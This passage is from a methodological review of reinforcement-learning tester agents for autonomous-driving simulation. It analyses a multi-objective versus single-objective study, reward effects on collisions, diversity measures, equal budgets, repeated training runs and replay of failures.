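This would still be a practical advantage, since one multi-objective network can replace several single-objective ones. But the advantage would come from varying the goal, so it wouldn't show that learning with a vector reward explores better. Running the multi-objective agent with fixed equal weights would show how much variety remains.

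### Reading the results for each pair

Wu and colleagues calculated many of the effect sizes for individual pairs from raw measurements, so which agent an Â above 0.5 favours depends on the measurement. It favours the multi-objective agent for jerk and speed difference, where higher values are worse violations, and the single-objective agent for distance, time to collision and route completion, where lower values are worse.

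For example, the pair of distance and route completion has an Â of 0.684 for route completion. The car usually got farther along its route when the multi-objective agent controlled the traffic, so the single-objective agent was better at delaying the car. Among the joint violations for this pair, Â is 0.933, an even larger advantage for the single-objective agent.

For the number of violations or collisions, an odds ratio above 1 always means that the multi-objective agent caused more. The table gives these odds ratios for each pair, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The last column gives the number of effectiveness measures on which each agent was ahead, with the multi-objective agent first.

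| Pair of requirements | Correlation | Odds ratio, joint violations | Odds ratio, collisions | Measures ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and time to collision | −0.24 | not available | 0.93 | 1–4 |
| Distance and route completion | 0.04 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 6–4 |
| Distance and jerk | 0.33 | 0.88 | 2.57* | 4–6 |
| Distance and speed difference | −0.10 | 1.25 | 0.60* | 4–6 |
| Time to collision and route completion | 0.08 | not available | 0.91 | 1–4 |
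| Time to collision and jerk | −0.16 | not available | 0.50* | 0–5 |
| Time to collision and speed difference | −0.13 | not available | 1.31* | 2–3 |
| Route completion and jerk | −0.48 | 1.62* | 0.50 | 7–3 |
| Route completion and speed difference | −0.54 | 1.94* | 12.25* | 7–3 |
| Jerk and speed difference | −0.53 | 3.26* | 12.98* | 7–3 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a tiny lead counts as much as a large one and several of the measures overlap.

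### Pairs that include time to collision

The single-objective agent did better on more measures than the multi-objective agent in all four pairs that included time to collision. Wu and colleagues attribute this to Interfuser's caution, which in effect turned these pairs into single-objective problems.

The results for jerk and speed difference support this explanation. In the pair of time to collision and speed difference, the odds ratio for breaking the speed requirement is 0.066, so the single-objective agent's odds were about 15 times as high. This ratio is larger than any in favour of the multi-objective agent. The difference in violation rates could still be modest, because any speed difference above zero counts as a violation, and rates as high as 99% and 87%, for example, would give a ratio of about 15.

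When Wu and colleagues paired route completion with time to collision, the multi-objective agent caused more route failures than the single-objective agent, with an odds ratio of 2.06. This does not fit the explanation that the pair had become a single-objective problem that suited the simpler method, because the single-objective agent should then have caused more route failures.

They also suggest that single-objective learning does better when two requirements are unrelated. Their example is distance and route completion, the only pair without a significant correlation, where the single-objective agent was better at delaying the car. Time to collision and route completion are a counterexample, because the multi-objective agent caused more route failures even though the correlation is close to zero (0.08, which is significant because there are many drives).

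### Two pairs with many more collisions

The multi-objective agent had its largest lead in collisions when the campaign tested speed difference together with route completion or jerk. The odds ratios were 12.25 and 12.98, but these do not measure how common the collisions were. With 600 drives per agent, a ratio of 12.25 could come from 56 collisions against 5 or from 280 against 40. The multi-objective agent would have crashed in about 9% of its drives in the first case and about 47% in the second.

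These are also the only two pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. Wu and colleagues suggest that multi-objective learning causes more collisions because it makes better use of strong relationships between requirements. Route completion and jerk don't fit this explanation well, because their correlation of −0.48 is almost as strong, but the multi-objective agent didn't cause more collisions than the single-objective agent for that pair.

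The reward design may also explain the large leads. An agent receives the collision reward of 10 only when the pair includes distance or time to collision. The two pairs with large leads included neither, so neither agent was directly rewarded for causing a crash, and the collisions were side effects of other behaviour. An agent that varies the traffic more may cause more collisions by chance. A comparison with random drives would test this, but the revision's main results do not include one.

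The joint violations follow a similar pattern. The multi-objective agent produced significantly more of them only in the three pairs that include neither distance nor time to collision. There was no significant difference in the three pairs that combine distance with route completion, jerk or speed difference. In those pairs, the large collision reward may have pushed both agents towards the same goal, whatever weights the multi-objective agent received. This is an inference, and the results on variety are partly evidence against it, since the multi-objective agent's traffic was more varied even with the collision reward.

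The three pairs of requirements combine route completion, jerk and speed difference, which all have strict thresholds. The extra joint violations may therefore include many drives in which the car was only slightly late, jolted briefly or had a small difference in speed. A developer who cares mainly about dangerous driving would find them less useful than the totals suggest.

### Differences between roads

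The revised results also vary by road, but less than by pair. The multi-objective agent was ahead on five of six effectiveness measures on Road 5, which has a four-way junction, and the single-objective agent was ahead on five of six on Road 6, which has a damaged surface. On the four straight roads, neither led by more than two measures. Wu and colleagues suggest that multi-objective learning may explore complex roads better, but warn that the effects are too small to rely on.

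None of the differences in joint violations on individual roads was statistically significant, but the tests could have had too little data to detect real differences. The overall lead of about five percentage points amounts to some 300 of 6,000 drives. The published odds ratios are 1.0 on Roads 1 and 3 and 0.8 on Road 6, so nearly all of the lead has to come from the other three roads, at about 100 drives each. A difference of 100 in 1,000 drives would easily be significant, so the tests for individual roads must have used far fewer data points, perhaps one average per pair of requirements.

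### What changed between the two versions

The first version reported 68 joint violations against none, and the revision reports 32 per 100 drives against 27. Wu and colleagues changed so much between the two that the results are not directly comparable:

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements tested | One pair | Ten pairs from five requirements |
| Requirement 1 | No collision with any object | At least 5 metres from other vehicles, on average |
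| Route requirement broken by | Missing the time limit, or a collision | Covering less than 100% of the route |
| Tester's actions | 36 ways to add a vehicle or pedestrian | 12 orders to two vehicles |
| Tester's state | 15 numbers about the car | 40 numbers about the car and both vehicles |
| Reward for a collision | 1 | 10 |
| Route reward based on | Total progress so far | Progress during the step |
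| Steps per drive | 6 | 5 |
| Random choice in the main results | Yes | No |

The pair in the revision closest to the original one is time to collision and route completion, the same two measurements the first version used for its rewards. In the revision, this pair has no usable result for joint violations because the car almost never broke the time-to-collision requirement under the new averaging rule. Collision counts are available, but their odds ratio of 0.91 is not significant, so the first version's lead of 77 collisions to 0 has disappeared.

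The collision reward is the most likely cause. Suppose that, in the first version, the single-objective agent earned 0.8 per step for delay and 0.3 for time to collision in slow traffic, an average of 0.55. Over six such steps, it would earn 3.3 without discounting. If it crashed in the first step, it would earn at most 1 and the drive would end. If it crashed in the last step, the best time for it to crash, it would add only 0.35 to the 3.3. With a collision reward of 10, it would earn 5.4 from a single crash, more than from the whole slow drive.

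With these invented numbers, a multi-objective agent with a weight of 0.9 on time to collision would gain 0.63 from a crash in the last step, nearly twice as much as the single-objective agent. Drives with such weights may therefore have taught MOEQT to cause collisions that equal weights gave little reason to cause. Raising the reward to 10 would have removed this advantage by giving both agents a strong reason to cause crashes. The revised results are consistent with this, because the single-objective agent went from causing no collisions to causing them in about 44% of its drives.

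The new actions probably made learning easier for both agents. The first version used 7,200 training steps for 36 actions, or about 200 tries per action. The revision uses 6,000 steps for 12 actions, or about 500 tries per action. The multi-objective agent reuses every step under many weights, which helps most when experience is scarce, so an easier task would reduce its lead.

The old actions may also have allowed crashes that are no longer possible. MOEQT could add a vehicle beside the car at any step, and its 15 crashes on Road 2 apparently came after one action. In the revision, neither agent caused a collision on Road 2. If Road 2 is the same in both versions, those crashes probably depended on how MOEQT placed new objects.

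The new definition of requirement 1 changes what counts as a joint violation. In the first version, every joint violation involved a crash, but in the revision, a car can also commit one by following too closely for most of the drive and arriving late. This helps explain why joint violations are so much more common in the revision, but not why the single-objective agent learned to cause collisions.

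The larger state could have helped the single-objective agent too, since that agent can now observe the vehicles it controls. The revision also specifies double Q-learning for the multi-objective agent. Checking the two code repositories would show whether MOEQT already used it.

No experiment varies these features one at a time, so the ranking of causes is an inference. The most useful test would be to repeat the revised experiment with the collision reward set back to 1. If the single-objective agent stopped causing collisions and the multi-objective agent kept causing them, the reward would explain most of the difference between the versions.

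### How far the results apply

Both versions tested one driving system, Interfuser, in one simulator. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend further case studies. It especially affects the results on time to collision, which depend on how cautiously Interfuser drives. A more aggressive system might break that requirement often, and the four pairs that favour single-objective learning could then turn out differently.

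There is also no clear sign that Wu and colleagues trained each agent more than once for the same task. They say they repeated each execution 100 times to allow for randomness, but this appears to refer to the 100 evaluation drives, which all use the same trained network. Those drives measure how reliably that network causes violations, but not whether a second training run would produce an equally effective network.

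This matters because reinforcement learning can give different results from different random starting values. The first version shows separate training curves for each road. If the revision also used a separate agent for each road, each pair's overall result depends on six networks per method, and its result on a single road depends on only one. An odds ratio of 13 could then come from one or two lucky training runs.

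The overall averages are less vulnerable to luck in individual runs, which should partly cancel out across ten pairs and six roads. The advantage in variety is the most reliable result in the revision because it appeared for almost every pair and on every road, which would be unlikely if it came from a few unusual runs.

The multi-objective agent also uses double Q-learning, which could give it an advantage, while the pseudocode for the single-objective agent uses the ordinary update. The two agents may also use different replay methods. The study therefore compares two complete programs, and some of the difference between them might remain if both learned from a single reward.

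Wu and colleagues advise testers to use multi-objective learning for variety and coverage, and single-objective learning for severe violations. The advice about variety has fairly consistent support if "variety" means variety in the traffic, not in the kinds of failure. The advice about severity has weaker support, because the overall differences are small and could result from the extra violations that the multi-objective agent found. When the two requirements concerned jerk and speed difference, the multi-objective agent's joint violations were more severe on both.

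## Checking a claim that a method covers more failures

A claim that one testing method covers more failures than another depends on what the testers count, how many drives they give each method, which other methods they include and how often they repeat the training. They should settle all four before seeing any results. Otherwise they could easily pick, from a dozen measures, one on which their favoured method happens to lead. After the campaign, they should replay the failures to see which happen again.

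### Choosing what to count

| Measure | What it tells developers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements broken at least once | Which rules the vehicle can break | Ten different ways of breaking one rule count as one |
| Joint violations | How often one drive breaks several requirements | Strict thresholds and linked signals inflate the number |
| Severity | How bad the failures are | The average falls when a method finds extra mild failures |
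| Distinct kinds of failure | How many different weaknesses the tests exposed | Someone has to decide which failures are of the same kind |

For a claim about coverage, the number of distinct kinds is usually the most useful, because each kind may need its own repair. Suppose two methods get the same number of drives and produce these invented results:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits a car that cuts in | 40 | 15 |
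| Hits a car that has stopped in the lane | 0 | 7 |
| Runs a red light | 0 | 3 |
| Total failures | 40 | 25 |
| Requirements broken | 1 | 2 |
| Kinds of failure | 1 | 3 |
| Average difference between the traffic's action sequences, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Method A finds 40 failures, 60% more than Method B, and the traffic it generates is more varied. But all 40 may come from one weakness in the vehicle, such as a slow reaction to other vehicles entering its lane. Method B finds that weakness and two others.

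The tester should write down the sorting rule in advance. The rule could group failures by which requirement was broken, which other road user was involved, what that road user did and what the car was doing. The person who sorts the failures should not know which method found them. Even then, two kinds of failure may have the same cause in the software. Developers can check this after the campaign by fixing the cause of one kind and replaying the others.

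The count should also separate failures that the vehicle under test caused from those caused by other traffic. *AdvFuzz* (2024) reports that the vehicle caused 87% of the violations its method found, more than seven times the share for rival methods. The rivals' share was therefore about 12% at most. At these rates, 40 violations found by AdvFuzz would include about 35 that the vehicle caused, while 100 found by a rival would include about 12.

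### Varied traffic and varied failures

Claims about variety usually rest on a distance between drives. The *Hamming distance* between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Suppose the tester agent gives these orders to the vehicle ahead:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 | keep lane | slow down | brake hard | keep lane | keep lane |
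| Drive 2 | keep lane | keep lane | slow down | brake hard | keep lane |
| Drive 3 | keep lane | slow down | change lanes | keep lane | keep lane |

Drives 1 and 2 contain the same manoeuvre, one step apart, but the distance between them is 3. The distance between drives 1 and 3 is only 1, although the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one and leaves the lane in the other.

Wu and colleagues average this distance over pairs of drives in two ways, counting either each distinct sequence once or every drive. The two averages can differ greatly. Suppose an agent repeats one sequence in 91 of 100 drives and uses nine others once each, and that all ten sequences differ at every step. The average over distinct sequences is 5, the highest possible, but the average over all drives is 0.86, because the two drives in most pairs follow the same sequence.

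Dynamic time warping, which can match movements that happen at different times, fills in a table of matching costs for two recordings x and y:

$$D(i,j) = d(x_i, y_j) + \min\left\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\right\}$$

Here $d(x_i, y_j)$ is the difference between instant $i$ of one recording and instant $j$ of the other, and $D(i,j)$ is the smallest total difference that any matching of the recordings up to those instants can give. The value of $D$ at the last instant of both recordings is the distance between the complete recordings.

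Suppose the gap between two cars is 10, 4, 10 and 10 metres in one drive, and 10, 10, 4 and 10 metres in another. Comparing the drives moment by moment gives a total difference of 0 + 6 + 6 + 0 = 12. Time warping matches the first 10 in the first drive with the first two 10s in the second, then 4 with 4, which gives a distance of 0.

Wu and colleagues apply the method to the relative position, rotation, velocity, acceleration and angular velocity of each pair of vehicles. Three vehicles form three pairs, so each instant is described by 15 numbers. They then average the distance over all pairs of drives, and 100 drives make 4,950 pairs.

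Both distances measure how much the traffic differs between drives, not whether the drives expose different weaknesses. Cars that cut in from the left and from the right, at different speeds, produce very different recordings, but the vehicle under test may hit them all for the same reason. A tester should therefore calculate the distances only for failing drives and report them with the number of kinds of failure.

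Coverage of the road has the same limitation. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) divides the driving area into 1-metre squares and counts how many the car passes through. In 40 iterations, its search covered more squares than either random search or AV-Fuzzer, an earlier testing tool. However, the search stops developing any test that adds no new square, so it could drop one in which the car follows a path already covered but brakes too late for a pedestrian.

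### Giving every method the same budget

A learning agent uses simulated drives for training before its evaluation begins, and a fair comparison counts them. In the first version of the Simula study, random choice found an average of 2.8 joint violations in 100 drives per road, and the multi-objective agent found 11.3. But the agent had already trained for 1,200 drives. If it trained separately for each road, it used 1,300 drives per road. At its average rate, random choice would have found about 37 joint violations in 1,300 drives.

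The training drives probably contained violations too, and the tester should archive and count those. Without them, the number of evaluation drives n that the agent needs to catch up follows from the totals of 68 and 17 joint violations in 600 drives:

$$\frac{68}{600}\,n = \frac{17}{600}\,(n + 1200) \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 400$$

Training is therefore more worthwhile for a long campaign. A tester who wants to reuse the agent on later versions of the driving software can divide the number of training drives among several campaigns, but first has to show that the agent still finds failures in those versions. The number should also include drives used to tune the settings.

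Other methods also need preparation. *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) introduced SAMOTA, an evolutionary search with a separate objective for each requirement. SAMOTA predicts which tests are worth simulating by using *surrogate models*, which approximate the simulator but take less computation to run.

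One version of SAMOTA started with an empty database and another with results from a prepared set of tests. In an earlier part of the study, the same preparation method produced 587 tests. Simulating that many would take roughly 49 to 98 hours at five to ten minutes each, while the campaign itself lasted two hours. The prepared version led for the first hour, but the gap had closed by 80 minutes, so the preparation made little difference to the outcome in this case.

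The time budget can also change the ranking. After 20 minutes, the older evolutionary method MOSA had found violations of more requirements on average than the version of SAMOTA that started empty, but by 80 minutes SAMOTA was ahead. A comparison should therefore show results throughout the campaign, not just at the end.

The unit used to measure the test budget also matters. In two hours, SAMOTA went through more than 800 generations of tests with its surrogate models, while MOSA and FITEST completed about five in the simulator. Elapsed time on identical hardware includes the surrogate calculations, which a count of simulations would leave out.

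### Choosing the rivals

Each rival answers a different question about a multi-objective learner:

| Rival | What a lead over it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random search with an archive | The method is better than chance |
| One learner per requirement, sharing the budget | Testing the requirements together saves simulations |
| Scalar learners with varied weights | A vector reward adds something beyond a change of weights |
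| Evolutionary search with several objectives | Learning to react during the drive helps |

Random search takes the least effort of these, and the MORLOT replication showed that it can be hard to beat. Wu and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because, they say, both of their agents significantly outperformed it in a pilot study. A random baseline for each of their ten pairs of requirements would still be useful, because the results varied so much between pairs.

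If five scalar learners with different weights share 1,300 drives, each gets 260, which may be too few to learn anything. The tester could instead give each method 6,500 drives, so that each scalar learner gets 1,300 and the multi-objective learner gets all 6,500.

Testing methods can be compared fairly only if they have the same control over the traffic and the same violation detector. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reports that its tool found 34 bugs and argues that AV-Fuzzer must miss 26 of them. This is partly because AV-Fuzzer changes only the paths of two nearby vehicles, which is a small part of what DriveFuzz can change, and partly because it checks only for collisions between vehicles. DriveFuzz also detects collisions with people and objects, and offences such as running a red light. Much of the difference in bugs found therefore comes from DriveFuzz's wider controls and broader detector. To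 compare the two search strategies, a tester would have to give AV-Fuzzer the same controls and detector.

The starting positions can also favour one method. According to *PAFOT* (2024), AV-Fuzzer and a later tool, MOSAT, often try manoeuvres far from the car and spend much of the search bringing other vehicles closer. PAFOT avoids this by moving the other vehicles within a grid of nine positions around the car. Wu and colleagues' agents also start with both vehicles fairly near the car, so an evolutionary method compared with them should start with the vehicles there too.

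### Published comparisons outside reinforcement learning

Evolutionary search provides older evidence on single and multiple objectives. *AV-FUZZER* describes a genetic algorithm that changes the manoeuvres of other road users to minimise one measure, the car's "safety potential" along its projected path. *MOSAT* (2022) describes a multi-objective genetic algorithm that looks for scenarios that are both challenging and diverse. On Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, it found 11 distinct types of safety violation, and six more distinct violations than earlier techniques found on the same road.

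The six extra violations are good evidence that MOSAT works as a complete tool, but weaker evidence that using multiple objectives helps, because MOSAT also introduced ready-made patterns of challenging manoeuvres and a way to run scenarios from several searches in one continuous drive. MOSAT also aims for diversity, which is different from giving each requirement its own objective.

*A search based framework for automatic generation of testing environments* offers a cleaner comparison. It tests its tool, AmbieGen, on three autonomous systems with a single-objective genetic algorithm, a multi-objective one and random search. Both genetic algorithms beat random search. The multi-objective one found scenarios of the same quality as the single-objective one, and more unique scenarios in the same time. Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage in variety for learning agents, but neither result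 shows how many different faults the scenarios exposed.

The SAMOTA experiment tested Pylot, a driving system made up of several neural networks, against six requirements in CARLA. Each method had 20 runs of two hours:

| Comparison | Effect size Â | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| SAMOTA against random search | 0.81–0.82 | yes |
| SAMOTA against MOSA | 0.75–0.77 | yes |
| SAMOTA against FITEST | 0.74–0.76 | yes |
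| MOSA against random search | 0.56 | no |
| FITEST against random search | 0.52 | no |

The ranges cover the two versions of SAMOTA. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the weak results for MOSA and FITEST to the small number of generations those algorithms completed, and expect SAMOTA's lead to shrink with a much longer budget. SAMOTA, MOSA and FITEST all keep the requirements separate, so the experiment cannot show whether separation helps. The results do suggest that separation alone is not enough to beat random search when simulations are slow.

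Camilli and Mirandola (2024) compared learning with evolutionary search more directly in *Multi-requirement Parametric Falsification*. Their probabilistic requirements limit how likely a violation may be, such as a car with automatic emergency braking coming too close to a crossing pedestrian. Before testing, the program calculates which ranges of the scenario's probabilities satisfy each requirement. It then searches for tests that push the probabilities out of those ranges.

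One version used evolutionary search and another used a learner similar to MORLOT. Each ran 30 times, with 900 simulations per run. Both beat random search. The evolutionary version always found more violations than the learning version and an existing method for testing several requirements.

This result is evidence against learning in that setting, but it does not settle whether learning helps tester agents. Camilli and Mirandola's learner keeps the conditions constant during each simulation, so unlike a tester agent, it cannot respond to what the car does.

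More recent work still disagrees about whether to test requirements separately. Camilli (2025), in *Parametric Falsification of Many Probabilistic Requirements Under Flakiness*, tested this approach on four systems with increasing numbers of requirements. It found significantly more violations, and more severe ones, than random search and two other methods, and the extra calculation beforehand added very little overhead. *Unified Search for Multi Requirement Falsification for Cyber Physical Systems* (2025) instead joins all requirements into one temporal-logic formula, because testing them in turn repeats computations. Camilli and Mirandola accept that a joint formula is efficient but object that it hides which requirement was violated. Logging each requirement separately would answer this objection.

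### Repeating the training

Suppose two methods are equally good. With either one, chance determines whether a training run produces a strong agent, which causes joint violations in 60% of its drives, or a weak agent, which causes them in 20%, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A researcher who trains each method once has a 50% chance of getting one strong agent and one weak one. In that case, with 100 evaluation drives per agent, the expected result is 60 joint violations against 20. A test that treats the drives as independent would give a p-value far below 0.001 for this result, even though the methods do not differ.

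The 100 drives are not independent trials of the method, because they all depend on the same trained network. A standard formula shows how much information they contain:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of drives and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between training runs. In the example, the variance between runs is 0.2² = 0.04 and the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so ρ is 1/6. For estimating the method's average success, 100 drives from one agent give about as much information as 5.7 independent drives. A thousand drives raise that only to 5.97, so more drives from the same agent cannot make up for a missing training run.

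The tester should therefore train each method several times from different random starting values, calculate one result per trained agent, and compare those results. The Mann–Whitney test, a common choice, ranks all runs together. If the methods are equally good, every arrangement of the ranks is equally likely. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six ranks belong to the first method. All the runs of one method rank above all the runs of the other in only two of these, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.1.

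| Training runs per method | Possible arrangements | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

Comparing three runs of each method can't give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the difference. Five runs of each can, but the p-value falls to 0.008 only if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

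Making several comparisons requires a stricter significance threshold. The SAMOTA study compared each method with four others, so it divided 0.05 by four to get 0.0125. Four runs per method would be too few to reach that threshold. For ten pairs of requirements, the same correction gives 0.005, which requires at least six runs per method.

Training two methods five times each on one road and one pair of requirements, with 1,300 drives per run, takes 13,000 drives. At five minutes per drive, that is more than 1,000 hours. If time is limited, testing two or three pairs with repeated training gives more reliable results than testing ten pairs with one training run each.

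### Replaying the failures

The same scenario can end differently when the tester runs it again. Camilli and Mirandola cite Afzal and colleagues, who identify this lack of repeatability as a critical difficulty in simulation testing. Camilli and Mirandola don't report how often it happens, and the rate can differ between set-ups, so a tester has to measure it for the simulator, driving system and hardware in use.

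Chance failures collect in the archive because the tester keeps only the drives that fail. Suppose 1,000 near misses each have a 2% chance of ending in a collision. About 20 will collide and enter the archive, and if the tester replays each once, fewer than one on average will fail again. A method that produces many near misses can therefore appear to find more failures than it does.

A replay should use the recorded actions of the other traffic. If the trained agent chooses the actions again, it may react to a small difference and create another scenario. Ten replays give a rough estimate of how often the failure occurs. If all ranges of failure rate seem equally plausible at first:

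- ten failures in ten replays put the true rate above 76% with 95% probability;
- three failures in ten put it between about 11% and 61% with the same probability.

A car that crashes in three out of ten replays may still have a serious weakness, so the archive should keep the scenario along with its failure rate. When comparing methods, the tester can count only scenarios that meet a minimum rate, such as eight failures in ten replays. If 12 of Method A's 40 failures and 20 of Method B's 25 meet that minimum, Method B has more failures that count, as well as more variety among them. Replaying all 65 failures ten times takes about 54 hours at five minutes per replay.

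To find the source of the variation, the tester can switch off the driving software and replay the car's recorded steering, throttle and brake commands. If the car's path still varies, the cause is in the simulator's physics or timing; otherwise, it is in the sensor data or the driving software.

### Other simulators and real vehicles

A failure that recurs in every replay may still depend on a peculiarity of the simulator, such as how it draws a pedestrian in fog or models tyre grip. The MORLOT, SAMOTA and Simula experiments all used CARLA, so their rankings of methods could partly reflect how well each method exploits CARLA's peculiarities.

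A second simulator can test whether a failure carries over. The tester should recreate the road, the starting positions and the paths of the other vehicles. Copying the throttle commands would not be enough, because the same command can produce a different speed in another simulator. The car may also arrive slightly earlier or later and miss the encounter. The tester should therefore try small shifts in the traffic's timing before concluding that the failure does not carry over.

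If a driving system can also control a real vehicle, as Ul Haq and colleagues say Pylot can, a tester could reproduce a few failures on a closed track, with soft targets in place of people and cars. Track tests are too slow and expensive for a whole archive of failures, so the tester should draw a random sample from each method's failures. Choosing the most convincing ones would make both methods look better than they are.
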